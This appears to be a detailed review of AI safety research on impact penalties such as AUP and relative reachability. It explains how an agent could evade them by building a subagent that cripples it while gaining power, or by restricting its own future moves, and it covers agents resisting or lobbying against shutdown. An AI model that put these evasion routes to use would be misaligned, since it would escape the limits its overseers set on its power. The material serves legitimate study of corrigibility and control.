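| Situation | P_A | P_pair | Penalty on gains: A / pair | Penalty on losses: A / pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA is one move from the red button, A is intact | 0 | 0.47 | 0 / 0.47 | 0 / 0 |
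| SA has A's legs and is ten moves away | −0.206 | 0.143 | 0 / 0.143 | 0.206 / 0 |

In both rows, a penalty on A's gains misses what the pair could do. A penalty on A's losses is never lower than the same penalty on the pair, and in the second row it is higher.

A can avoid the penalty on losses if SA keeps obeying it. As long as A can order SA to the red button and SA would get there in time, A's attainable utility doesn't fall below 0.206. A can then order SA to walk past the red button to the blue one. To avoid the penalty on gains, by contrast, A needs a subagent it doesn't control.

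Relative reachability therefore still works when A builds a subagent. But it was never designed to stop an agent from gaining power, as the off-switch test showed. Armstrong commented that, for low impact, it would have been better if the restriction on gaining power had survived and the restriction on losing it had failed.

### AUP and the powerless master

AUP penalises gains and losses alike, so its f is the absolute value. Armstrong splits this into the two functions above:

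|P| = max(P, 0) + max(−P, 0).

A subagent affects the two halves of the penalty differently. The penalty on losses applies to A and the subagent together, so the pair can't become much worse at pursuing an auxiliary reward than A would have been in the baseline. The penalty on gains covers only what they actually do. Krakovna had expected AUP with the initial inaction baseline to avoid the subagent problem, as relative reachability does, and this is true of the half that penalises losses.

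To keep the whole penalty at zero, A needs some control over a subagent, but not in a way that raises A's attainable utility. Suppose A was eight moves from the red button and has given SA the only pair of legs. SA then has to stay within eight moves of the button and go there if A orders it to, taking exactly eight turns even if it could arrive sooner. This keeps A's attainable utility at 0.43, and SA can meanwhile do other things, as long as it doesn't press the button. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card, so that he could always withdraw more.

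Having to stay within eight moves of one button restricts an ordinary robot, and more auxiliary rewards would add more such restrictions. A more powerful SA is less restricted. If it can teleport, it can keep its promise from anywhere by waiting seven turns and then jumping to the red button. The half of AUP that penalises losses can therefore give SA a reason to become more powerful.

Armstrong's general argument works in a similar way. SA first cripples A with A's help, so that A can only do nothing or ask SA to increase one of the auxiliary rewards. SA then has to satisfy two conditions for each reward:

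- If A does nothing, the reward stays at or below the level that A could have achieved from the baseline state.
- If A asks, SA can raise the reward to at least that level.

To keep the penalty at exactly zero, SA must also not exceed that level if A asks, as in the example with the eight turns, though A never actually asks, as in the teleporter world. Armstrong thinks SA could satisfy both conditions if it made itself powerful enough. The facts in twenty billion questions are supposed to include some that would change as soon as an AI began to expand. If the designers don't choose the auxiliary rewards for AUP with the same aim, SA could become very powerful without noticeably increasing any of them. It could then control them directly.

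The penalty for creating SA has to stay low as well. The stepwise solution, in which SA takes itself apart if A pursues an auxiliary reward, isn't always enough, because A's earlier actions may already have moved the world away from the baseline. Armstrong instead assumes that SA can raise A's attainable utility above the baseline value or lower it below. SA can then match the baseline value exactly, for example by choosing randomly between raising and lowering it, with the right probabilities.

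A can easily lower its attainable utility by making itself vulnerable to SA. A can probably also raise this utility with SA's help, though this depends on the reward. If SA can't match the baseline for every reward, it only has to keep the total penalty lower than A's other options would. SA can control A's attainable utilities more finely than A's ordinary actions can, so Armstrong concluded that minimising the penalty could even require A to build a subagent.

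In Armstrong's extreme version of the idea, a crippled A sits inside a box that is part of SA. SA has promised to obey A's orders in certain circumstances, but those circumstances never arise and A never gives an order. A faces the full penalty D, but SA faces only the weaker penalty d, which doesn't prevent it from gaining a great deal of power. Armstrong describes this SA as A with fewer restrictions. From the outside, it would look like a single robot that pursues R0 and has become far more powerful than its designers intended. He adds that an agent can achieve something similar without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions.

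### Penalties that do not mention the agent

A subagent gives A no such advantage against a non-indexical penalty such as twenty billion questions, because A's abilities don't appear in the penalty's formula. If SA changes prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, the penalty is the same as if A had changed them. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong points out that it doesn't matter whether SA is independent or an extension of A.

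A can still build SA. The penalty depends on changes in the variables, and SA may not change any of them while it stays inside A's workshop. But once SA starts to affect the outside world, A incurs the same penalty as if it had acted itself. Armstrong mentions a possible exception, in which A might want to build SA so far away that SA's actions don't affect the variables. But A would then have the same reason to go there itself, so the problem comes from the choice of variables and would exist without subagents.

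### Results for both baselines

Armstrong's summary table lists whether a subagent can neutralise each kind of penalty.

| Penalty | Stepwise inaction baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical, such as twenty billion questions | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on losses of power | Yes | No |
| Indexical, on gains in power | Yes | Mostly |

The middle column applies to a stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts, while the right-hand column is a better guide to one with them. "Mostly" reflects the restriction on what A and SA actually do.

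A second table covers the three penalties by name, all with the initial inaction baseline. Armstrong judges that A can build a subagent under twenty billion questions and relative reachability, but that the subagent doesn't neutralise the penalty. For relative reachability, this assumes that the states don't record details of the agent or its subagents. If they did, building SA could make some states unreachable. Under AUP, he thinks A can "probably" build a subagent and that it "mostly" neutralises the penalty. He says "probably" because it is difficult to build SA without changing A's attainable utility along the way.

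Armstrong considers the result much worse for AUP than for relative reachability. A subagent largely defeats AUP's purpose of limiting an agent's power, but the agent can still reach many states, which is what relative reachability was meant to ensure. A reader replied that the two measures formally have the same problem and differ in practice only because AUP is designed for low power and relative reachability for high power. In a note on the table, Armstrong agrees that the outcome technically depends on f. For example, AUP with a penalty only on losses would give the same protection as relative reachability but would no longer restrict gains in power.

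### Why not count the subagent's power?

One response to the red-button example is to add SA's attainable utility to the penalty. SA could collect 0.9 when next to the red button, so A would incur a penalty for sending it there. Armstrong objects that designers would have to identify subagents in advance and work out which policies each could follow.

Armstrong asks what would happen if a boulder rolled past the red button in SA's place. It makes no sense to calculate how much reward the boulder could collect if it decided to turn south, because the laws of physics determine its path. But A could also build a very simple SA whose program always moves it straight ahead, and that program runs on a machine that obeys the same laws of physics. It is hard to explain why this SA has other policies to count if the boulder has none.

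The argument is most convincing for very simple machines, which are also the least worrying. A robot that can only go straight ahead won't gain much power. The SA that cripples A and keeps dozens of attainable utilities constant has to plan and respond to events, so it makes more sense to ask what it could do with a different goal. Designers would still have to draw a line between the boulder and this SA. Armstrong had already argued in *Tackling the subagent problem* that an AI would then have a reason to build something that falls just outside the definition. A broad definition could also cover people, since they plan and respond to events too. If their power counted towards the penalty, A could reduce the penalty by keeping them weak.

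A reader of the illustrated post compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son, Carl, breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and people use a complicated set of rules to decide. The reader therefore expected a robust impact measure to need a lot of detail about the agent's surroundings. Turner disagreed, because he considered responsibility a distraction in measuring impact and saw evidence that simple measures already worked in complex environments. But the agents in the SafeLife tests couldn't build other agents, so those results don't show whether a simple measure can handle a subagent.

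### Many rewards and many constraints

Armstrong's mathematical result is stronger for losses than for gains. For losses, it gives a guarantee that holds in any environment, provided the designers use a fixed baseline and penalise only losses. For gains, it shows that D_A can be low without D_pair being low, as happens in the red-button world. Whether this happens in other environments depends on what A can build and which auxiliary rewards the designers choose.

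A larger set of auxiliary rewards might make the escape harder. In his first example, the teleporters, Armstrong suggested that AUP with a rich enough set would resemble twenty billion questions, but that such a set would be excessive and would probably prevent the agent from doing anything. Turner answered that a rich set doesn't necessarily have this effect. He proposed using every weighted sum of the pixels in the agent's camera image as an auxiliary reward. There are infinitely many of these sums, but they all concern what the agent sees, while twenty billion questions concerns facts all over the world. Turner also suggested spreading probability as evenly as possible over all the rewards that depend on the agent's observations.

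Turner's examples show that a large set of rewards can differ greatly from a long list of facts about the world, but they may not help against a subagent. After A has built SA, the penalty on gains limits only how far the auxiliary rewards actually rise. If those rewards depend on A's camera, SA can act out of sight while A looks at the same wall as before. The remaining restriction could then be much weaker than the one imposed by twenty billion questions, even with infinitely many rewards.

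Armstrong acknowledges that outside his toy examples, an escape from AUP has to satisfy many constraints at once. These limit the power of A, of SA and of the two together, which orders SA obeys, and how SA would behave in situations that never occur. The more auxiliary rewards there are, the more constraints SA has to satisfy. Building SA may also use up resources, for which SA would have to compensate A, and a badly placed SA could block A's path.

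Armstrong still expects a capable agent to evade the penalty. He found ways around it himself in a few simple worlds, and an advanced AI would have far more actions to choose from. The subagent would also be intelligent enough to handle several constraints at once, and it wouldn't have to satisfy all of them perfectly. However, Armstrong doesn't calculate the penalties for a world with many auxiliary rewards.

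The reader who summarised his first post for the *Alignment Newsletter* described a case where the penalty might prevent the escape. Suppose A has the time and materials to build only a few subagents, and a specialist for one auxiliary reward is easier to build than a general-purpose agent. A's attainable utility would then depend mainly on the specialists it could build. If A used its materials on a general-purpose SA, it could no longer build those specialists, and its attainable utility might fall for every auxiliary reward at once. The penalty on these losses could be large enough to stop A from building SA.

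Armstrong again replied that SA could adjust A's prospects, and added that SA could build more subagents if needed. That would work once SA was running and powerful enough. Until then, A would have used up materials without having a subagent that could make up for the loss, and AUP could penalise A on each turn.

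## Attempts to repair the penalty, 2019–2020

Turner agreed that a subagent could defeat the version of AUP that uses auxiliary rewards. In February 2020, he proposed a version that drops those rewards and instead penalises the agent for becoming better at its own task. Armstrong described a subagent that evades this version too, and Turner later came to prefer the older one.

### A proxy for power

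Turner explained the weakness with a single auxiliary reward, which gives 1 for every turn the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Hoarding resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all improve an agent's chances of staying on, so its attainable utility for this reward is a good proxy for its power. Turner thought that if the penalty compared these chances after a week of waiting instead of a single turn, it would catch all the classic catastrophe scenarios without designers having to describe human values.

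A clever agent could nevertheless keep the proxy constant while its real power grew. Turner imagined an agent that builds a machine to watch the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine limits it to the prospects it had before. The agent's attainable utility for survival never changes, but its ability to do its task can grow enormously. The machine does the same job as Armstrong's subagent, which dismantles itself whenever the main agent pursues an auxiliary reward.

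Turner attributes the problem to penalising one thing when the agent wants another. Agents usually gain power because it helps them achieve their own goals. An agent that searches hard for plans that serve its goal without changing the penalised proxy will tend to find ones that increase its power.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's repair rests on a claim he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. He proposes that if an agent's goal is not aligned with human interests, the best policy for that goal tends to cause a catastrophe, because power is useful for achieving the goal. For example, a robot built to make paperclips and a robot built to make staples will both compete with people for resources, even if neither is hostile to them.

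If the conjecture is true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. Designers could then ask an agent for paperclips, forbid it to gain power and leave everything else people value unspecified. Turner hoped that such an agent would make its paperclip production a little more efficient instead of building lots of factories, copying itself or doing nothing. He accepted that the restriction would also hold back an agent with good intentions. For example, nobody could ask it to protect the world from more dangerous AIs, because that takes power.

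The conjecture concerns agents in the real world, or in a similarly complex world with other agents, so a harmless program that plays perfect noughts and crosses doesn't refute it. It also describes only a tendency. In 2021, Turner and colleagues published a theorem that supports part of the conjecture. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and showed that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this theorem does not establish that AI agents would pursue their goals to catastrophic lengths. The conjecture therefore remains unproven, and the safety of the repair depends on it.

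### Four changes to the formula

Turner started from AUP with one auxiliary reward. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| / Q_aux(s, ∅)

where R is the primary reward and Q_aux is the action value for the auxiliary reward. He then changed the penalty in four steps.

Two small examples show what each step does. In the first, a robot has one machine and earns 1 for each paperclip. On each turn, it can either pull a lever to make one paperclip or build a second machine, after which each pull makes two. With γ = 0.9, the robot's discounted future reward is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 with two machines and 0.9 × 20 = 18 with one, because the best plan with one machine is to build the second immediately. In the second example, a robot has only a box of finished paperclips, which it can hand over once for a reward of 5.

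**Use the agent's own reward.** Turner replaced the auxiliary reward with R itself:

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

where Q is now the action value for R. An agent could become much better at its task without becoming better at surviving, as measured. But it can't become better at R without becoming better at R, so the proxy and the motive can no longer come apart.

The agent maximises R minus the penalty, not R alone. Turner answered that the penalty can only reduce the total. The agent's attainable utility for R is therefore at least as large as its attainable utility for R minus the penalty, so a limit on the first also limits the second. He noted a gap in this argument, since the smaller quantity can still rise until it reaches the larger one.

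**Ignore immediate reward.** Q includes the reward the agent earns this turn, so the first version penalises the robot for every paperclip it makes. Turner wanted to penalise only gains in power, so he compared the values of the states that follow:

λ · |E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)]| / Q(s, ∅)

Here s′ is the next state if the agent takes action a, s″ is the next state if it does nothing, and E is the expected value. Pulling the lever does not change the robot's future, so its penalty falls to zero. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this penalty is safe only if it is safe for an agent to gain as much reward as it can in a single step, since the penalty no longer covers such reward.

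**Rescale by the cost of inaction.** Suppose an agent can already achieve 90% of the highest possible reward. Turner thought that getting from 50% to 90% might take no more than being useful to the designers and adopting basic security precautions, while getting from 90% to 99% would probably mean taking power away from people. Yet the second gain is smaller in absolute terms, and dividing it by Q(s, ∅), which grows as the agent becomes more powerful, shrinks it further. A one-turn comparison also gives almost no penalty for preventing a shutdown that is still five minutes away. Turner therefore divided by V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the value the agent would lose by wasting one turn:

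λ · |E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)]| / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

If doing nothing is the best action, the divisor is zero and the agent does nothing. Otherwise, an agent that takes the best action for R on a turn with no immediate reward receives a penalty of λ/γ, however small the change in its prospects.

**Penalise only increases.** The new divisor makes the penalty for losses very large. When the second robot hands over its box, its future value drops from 5 to 0, while waiting a turn would have cost it only 0.5. The penalty is 10λ for a reward of 5. An agent that deliberately follows a modest plan also lowers its own prospects, and Turner didn't want to discourage that. The final penalty is

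λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The penalties in the two examples change as follows.

| Penalty after each change | Pull the lever | Build a second machine | Hand over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own reward | 0.06λ | 0.11λ | 0.11λ |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0 | 0.12λ | 1.11λ |
| Rescaled | 0 | 1.11λ | 10λ |
| Only increases | 0 | 1.11λ | 0 |

The final version penalises only building the second machine, the one action that makes a robot more capable. The robot at the machine gets a total of 10 if it keeps pulling the lever and 18 − 1.11λ if it builds the second machine first. It therefore does not build the second machine when λ exceeds 7.2.

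Turner thought the choice of ∅ hardly mattered any more, and that even a randomly chosen action would do unless it systematically made the agent better at R. He argued that designers could safely lower λ from a high starting value if the penalty for every catastrophic plan were, for example, at least ten times the penalty for the most impactful plan they would accept.

### Why a powerful subagent should lose its appeal

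Under the old penalty, A could gain from building a subagent, SA, because SA could increase the task reward, R, while keeping A's attainable utility for the auxiliary rewards unchanged. The new penalty uses R in place of the auxiliary rewards. A's attainable utility for R is the most R it could get, including through anything SA would do for it. If SA keeps this at its old level, it can't also bring in more R than A could have obtained before. Turner asked why A would then build such a subagent at all.

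He allowed that A could have one reason to build a subagent. A's attainable utility may fluctuate slightly during an ordinary plan, and each small rise incurs a penalty, so a subagent could help by smoothing out the fluctuations. He doubted that an all-powerful subagent would be the most efficient way to do this. But he listed the incentive to smooth out fluctuations, and to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible, among the main remaining problems.

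Turner checked the final formula in Correction, the gridworld with the off switch. AUP without a model or rollouts had disabled the switch and completed the level whenever λ was at most 1. With the new penalty, the agent disabled the switch only when λ was at most 0.125. The old agent incurred almost all of its penalty for reaching the goal, while the new one could reach the goal without penalty but was penalized for following the best route to it.

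The result is encouraging about off switches but provides little evidence about subagents, since the agent in Correction can't build anything. It also doesn't show that the agent does useful work at weights above 0.125. Turner called the result a sanity check and left open whether the formula would produce the mild behaviour he wanted in richer environments.

### The counterexample from Ofer and Armstrong

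Armstrong sent Turner a counterexample, based on a problem that a commenter called Ofer had noticed first. Once SA exists, A can avoid all further penalties by doing nothing forever, as in the teleporter world. None of Turner's four changes affects this fault in the stepwise baseline.

A still has to build SA without a penalty. Suppose this takes N turns and is close to the best plan for R. A starts by writing SA's program, which depends on when SA is finished:

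- If SA is finished after N turns, it restrains A for one turn and then maximises R.
- If SA is finished after N + 1 turns, it maximises R immediately.

Suppose N is 5 and SA's work is worth 100 from the moment it begins. If A builds without a break, SA is ready after five turns, waits for one and starts work after six. If A pauses for a turn, SA is ready after six turns and starts at once. Both futures are worth 0.9⁶ × 100 ≈ 53, so building and pausing have equal value on every turn, and the penalty for building is zero. Without the deliberate delay, the plan would be worth 59, so A gives up about a tenth of the value to avoid the penalty.

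The example works if A has a slightly better plan than building SA but passes it over because of the penalty. This fits Armstrong's assumption that building SA is only close to the best plan. If building SA were exactly the best plan, pausing would be equally good, so the divisor V(s) − Q(s, ∅) would be zero and under Turner's rule A would do nothing.

The counterexample also shows where the argument against subagents fails. SA only has to make sure that, on each turn, acting and pausing lead to equally good futures. It doesn't have to keep A's attainable utility at its original level, so both futures can be far better than anything A could have achieved alone.

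Turner replied that the flaw lay in how the formula measures inaction, not in the idea of penalising gains in power. He said that with the auxiliary rewards gone, this measurement was the next thing an agent could exploit. He added that critics had often announced a problem that doomed AUP, and that each had turned out to be a fixable design choice. He expected the same again, based on Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. He conceded that this problem had survived all his other improvements, but thought this was only weak evidence that it was harder. Armstrong later traced the fault to an agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, with or without a subagent, and Turner basically agreed.

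### The dispute of May 2020

In May 2020, Krakovna objected to the new version for reasons mostly unrelated to subagents. She argued that impact matters to people because it changes their ability to get what they want. A varied set of random rewards has a decent chance of covering the outcomes people care about, but the agent's own reward usually isn't a good approximation of human preferences, and an impact measure would be unnecessary if it were.

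Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made the same objection. To prevent a catastrophe, designers want to protect a person's ability to pursue their own goals. The formula instead limits the AI's ability to pursue its own goal, which is assumed to be different. This protects the person only if it keeps the AI's power low in general. Shah didn't believe it would, unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

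Turner answered that the penalty was never meant to preserve human values directly. Under the conjecture, a catastrophe requires an agent to seek power, which it does for its own purposes. The penalty should therefore be based on the agent's own reward.

Krakovna, who credited Shah with the point, expected that the task and the penalty would directly oppose each other under the new formula. The agent would then either do nothing or maximise its reward, depending on the weight.

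The paperclip robot shows how this can happen. Suppose it starts three squares from the machine. Each step towards the machine improves its prospects for R, so each step incurs a penalty of 1.11λ, the same as for building the second machine. If λ is below about 3.4, the robot walks over and builds the second machine, exactly as it would without a penalty. If λ is higher, it stays where it is. A robot already at the machine would run only one machine if λ were above 7.2, but at those values the walk is not worthwhile. The designers want the robot to walk over and run a single machine, but no value of λ makes it do so.

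Shah had earlier given a more general reason. Optimising for R means acting over time to make R as large as possible, and every step of a long plan makes the agent better able to obtain R, except actions that pay off immediately. Telling an agent to optimise R without becoming more able to optimise R is therefore close to telling it to be short-sighted. He thought auxiliary rewards had been a good proxy for power, even if a subagent could game them, and that the new version had mostly lost this benefit.

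Turner defended the idea with the example of a factory manager whose employer wants many paperclips this month but will fire him for increasing production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah asked what would count as increasing capacity, and whether the manager could repair broken machines, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a different source of steel to reduce defects. Shah also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and left them for later. They are awkward for him because he had wanted his paperclip agent to improve its efficiency, and switching steel would do that.

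Krakovna also doubted the conjecture itself. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. She imagined an AI that earns its reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. If it carelessly lets one escape, most life on Earth could die, but the AI becomes no better at designing viruses. The new formula would therefore not penalise it for the pandemic, though it would penalise it for reading biology textbooks.

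This is the strongest of her objections because it applies even if the formula works perfectly. The formula also misses smaller side effects that don't make the agent better at its task, such as destroying every green pattern in SafeLife. Krakovna considered the ability to avoid such damage essential to any impact measure. Random auxiliary rewards can prevent it by penalising losses, but the final version of the new formula ignores losses. By making that change, Turner also gave up the half of the penalty that Armstrong had proved a subagent can't evade when the baseline is fixed.

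Turner agreed that the new version was wildly inappropriate for SafeLife, where there are no other agents to gain power over. He was thinking of superintelligent systems, and argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would foresee getting into trouble. He had started with power because designers who couldn't prevent power-seeking couldn't prevent both power-seeking and small side effects. His reply covers damage that people would notice and punish, but not a virus that escapes through carelessness and leaves nobody to object.

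Krakovna pointed out that the new version of the penalty had been tested only on the off-switch gridworld. She proposed another test, in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. With a good penalty, the agent should choose the first option at some penalty weight, rather than switch directly from the second to the third as the weight increases. She also suspected that the repeated corrections to the formula signalled further problems.

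By this time, Turner accepted that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped, though he remained slightly more optimistic about the agent's own reward in the superintelligent case. Later, a reader asked how an agent could make paperclips if all it could do on the next turn was start moving its arm towards the wire. Turner agreed that the final formula penalises an agent for moving towards its objective, and said he now thought it better to penalise average gains across many rewards. He had also become pessimistic about finding any simple formula that captured the idea. In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still describes the version of AUP with separate auxiliary rewards.

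### Subagents that can be stopped

Koen Holtman took the opposite approach to subagents. He wanted an agent to preserve its flexibility, expecting this to make it prefer subagents it could still control. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first version 2019) studies corrigibility, which means that an agent doesn't resist when authorised people correct its goals or switch it off.

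His example is a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, each petrol car earns −2. The agent can make ten cars per turn and can build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes ten petrol cars per turn. One type of subagent obeys a stop signal and the other ignores it, but both cost the same.

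An ordinary reward maximiser foresees that people will press the button, so it builds a second line that they can stop, but it also lobbies them to delay the press. Holtman's safety layer removes the reason to lobby by compensating the agent for the reward it loses when people press the button. However, the agent then plans as if nobody will ever press it, so it has no reason to prefer a second line that people can stop.

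Holtman fixed this with a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's attainable utility for the after-button reward falls below 5. A second line that can't be stopped loses 20 on every turn after the button press, while the first line can earn only 10 by making electric cars, so the attainable utility is negative and the penalty applies. A stoppable line causes a loss for only one turn, until the signal takes effect. With this penalty, the agent builds only the stoppable type.

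Like AUP, this penalty uses attainable utility for a reward that the agent isn't currently pursuing, but it penalises only losses. As in Armstrong's gridworld, it gives the agent a reason to keep control of its subagent. Armstrong's agent, A, never used that control, but in Holtman's factory the button changes the agent's goal, so the agent has a reason to send the stop signal.

The protection covers only what the after-button reward measures. Suppose the second line makes petrol engines instead of complete cars. The reward counts only complete cars, so an unstoppable engine line would not reduce it, and the agent has no reason to avoid building one. Designers could add a penalty for any subagent that can't be stopped, but they would have to define "subagent" and "stopped" without loopholes. Holtman gives the hard case of a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for the agent's cars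 and receive a subsidy from the agent. After the button press, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

He therefore relied mainly on a general incentive. An agent that is unsure which goals it will pursue later does better with subagents it can stop and redirect, even if the controls require extra resources. Designers could strengthen this incentive by ensuring that components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest on the market.

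In July, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) generalised the penalty to a large set of rewards for different products and activities, so that a car factory could, for example, switch quickly to making paperclips. Holtman noted that this resembled AUP, but he aimed to keep the agent's own sensors and actuators flexible, not necessarily to protect its surroundings. He expected that, when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, such penalties would make an agent build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect.

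That expectation rests on an informal argument rather than a proof. Holtman described the mathematics of safe subagent creation as still largely open, partly because models with many agents in the same world are so complex. He also cited game-theoretical arguments that building an unstoppable subagent can be the winning move in some competitive situations.

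## Evading the penalty without a subagent, July 2020

Armstrong's February post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, traces the loophole to the agent's ability to limit itself, which doesn't require a subagent. AUP measures what an agent could do later, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own later actions. One way is to build a subagent and give up control over it, which allows very fine limits because the agent can write them into the subagent's program. An agent could also jam its own wheels or lock part of its own software.

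Armstrong illustrates this with the gridworld in which a short corridor leads past the red button. If A first makes itself unable to turn while walking, its attainable utility for the red button no longer rises, and A can take the short corridor itself. If the restriction takes no time to impose, A reaches the blue button after 9 turns, for a discounted reward of 0.387. The plan with a subagent takes 14 turns and earns 0.229, so an agent that can restrict itself this quickly doesn't need a subagent.

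### The robot that blocks its own way south

Armstrong worked out a fuller example in July. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (2020) had just described the conflict between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Armstrong responded with *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, which begins with the stepwise baseline.

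A robot can move north, south, east or west, or do nothing. It gets a reward of r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward gives p the first time it stands on a red button, which is seven squares away at the start. When the robot is n squares from the red button, its attainable utility for that button is pγⁿ. A move that changes the distance from n to m therefore incurs a penalty of p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

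The short route to the blue button takes eight moves. The distance to the red button falls from seven squares to three, then rises to seven again. On the way in, each penalty is the value after the move minus the value before it, so the intermediate values cancel and leave p(γ³ − γ⁷). The way out adds the same amount, for a total of 2p(γ³ − γ⁷). The long route takes 46 moves. It stays at least seven squares from the red button but goes as far away as 30. AUP also penalises losses of value, so the total is 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

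Armstrong then gives the robot a third option, which is to block its own southward move for the next k turns, where k is more than 30. It can do this before setting out, without using up a turn. The fastest way to the red button is then to go to the square three squares north of it, wait for the block to end and take three steps south. This takes k + 3 turns, so imposing the block incurs a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γᵏ⁺³). After that, no step along the short route changes how soon the robot could reach the red button, so the walk incurs no penalty.

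With γ = 0.8, p = 1, r = 2, a penalty weight of 1 and a block of 50 turns, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Moves | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 8 | 0.336 | 0.605 | −0.269 |
| Long route | 46 | 0.000 | 0.417 | −0.417 |
| Block south, then short route | 8 | 0.336 | 0.210 | 0.126 |

Without the block, the robot does best by staying where it is. With the block, it walks past the red button, along the squares the penalty had deterred it from using. Armstrong notes that blocking beats staying put whenever r is larger than p/γ, which is 1.25 here.

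Armstrong also claims that blocking beats both routes, but this depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, blocking is only slightly better, since the robot loses 0.475 by blocking and 0.501 by taking the short route. At γ = 0.95, it loses 0.632 by blocking and 0.318 by taking the short route, so it would do better to walk past the red button unblocked. Armstrong discounts the reward but not the penalties. If he discounted both, the unblocked walk would be the better plan even at γ = 0.9.

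The block incurs a large penalty because it destroys almost all of the robot's attainable utility for the red button. A finer restriction avoids this penalty. Suppose the robot arranges that it would need exactly seven turns to reach the red button from anywhere on the short route. From three squares away, for example, it would have to wait four turns before going south. Its attainable utility then stays at γ⁷ throughout, so it incurs no penalty at any discount factor and scores the full 0.336.

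Armstrong describes a similar restriction for the starting-state and initial inaction baselines. In this world, both compare the robot with one that never left its starting place. The penalty on every turn is p|γ⁷ − γⁿ|, where n is the current distance. With γ = 0.8, it adds up to 1.04 on the short route and 7.77 on the long one. A robot that can't reach the red button in fewer than seven turns no longer incurs a penalty for approaching it.

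Inaction rollouts don't remove the incentive either. Armstrong suggested in a footnote that a rollout of length l would multiply each penalty by γˡ. Turner corrected him, since the rollout in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares the values at the end of two periods of waiting and applies no further discount. A robot that waits three squares away is still three squares away afterwards, so the penalties for walking stay the same. The block has to outlast the rollout. If it ends sooner, the robot is free to go south at the end of the rollout, and approaching the red button incurs a penalty again. A permanent block works with a rollout of any length.

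### Paying for fewer choices

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its later choices. The robot in the table would give up as much as 0.126 for the block, on top of the penalty, because its best alternative scores 0.

An ordinary reward maximiser has no reason to give up reward for this. It can ignore any option it doesn't want, so an extra option can't lower the highest total reward it can achieve. Armstrong allows for exceptions in game theory, where a commitment can change what other players do, and in anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world. A gridworld with a single robot involves neither. He warns that a time-inconsistent agent is vulnerable to money pumps, in which it loses reward to its environment and gains nothing in return.

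The robot's case also differs from the usual human one, such as a dieter who pays someone to lock away the biscuits because he expects to eat them otherwise. The robot accepts a loss to give up going south, which it would never have done. The red button earns it nothing, so it would walk straight to the blue button with or without the block. Going south matters only because AUP calculates what the robot would achieve if it pursued the red button, and in that calculation the robot goes south.

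### The source of the inconsistency

Two features of the penalty could be responsible. One is that the stepwise baseline resets every turn, so the robot's standard of comparison keeps changing. The other is that AUP searches over the agent's own possible policies to find the best one for each auxiliary reward. In his follow-up of 9 July 2020, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong argues that the search is the cause.

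He writes the penalty in its most general form as a function

f(μ, M, s, s′)

where μ is the environment, M is the set of actions available to the agent, s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. With the starting-state or initial inaction baseline, nothing the agent does can affect s′, so s′ is a constant. If f doesn't depend on M either, the penalty depends only on the current state. It is then an ordinary (negative) reward for being in that state, and an agent that maximises ordinary rewards has no reason to limit its own choices.

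With the stepwise baseline, s′ depends on the previous state, so if f doesn't depend on M, the penalty is a function of the previous and current states. Many ordinary reward functions have this form, so the agent still has no reason to restrict itself. The incentive to do so comes only from the dependence on M, not from the reset.

Suppose the gridworld's penalty used the robot's distance from the red button on the map, instead of the number of turns the robot would need to reach it. Both routes would have the same penalties as before, and the baseline would still reset every turn. But the robot would gain nothing from blocking the southward move, because that doesn't change any distance on the map.

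Removing the search would not close every loophole. A subagent defeats even twenty billion questions under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, and in that case the reset is the cause.

### Fewer actions or a different state

One possible remedy, given this argument, is to use only penalties that don't depend on the agent's set of actions. Armstrong points out that this condition is less solid than it looks, because it relies on a clear distinction between actions and states.

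One can describe the blocked robot as having lost the action "south" from its set M, which changes the penalty. Under this description, the robot restricts its own choices and is time-inconsistent.

The other way is to leave M alone and add states. Each state s gets a second version that is identical except that trying to go south has the same effect as doing nothing. An engineer might describe a robot with a jammed wheel this way, as the same robot in a "jammed" state. M is now the same at all times, so the penalty depends only on the state, and the robot counts as time-consistent. Its future self still has every action, but the robot has put it in a state where one of them doesn't work.

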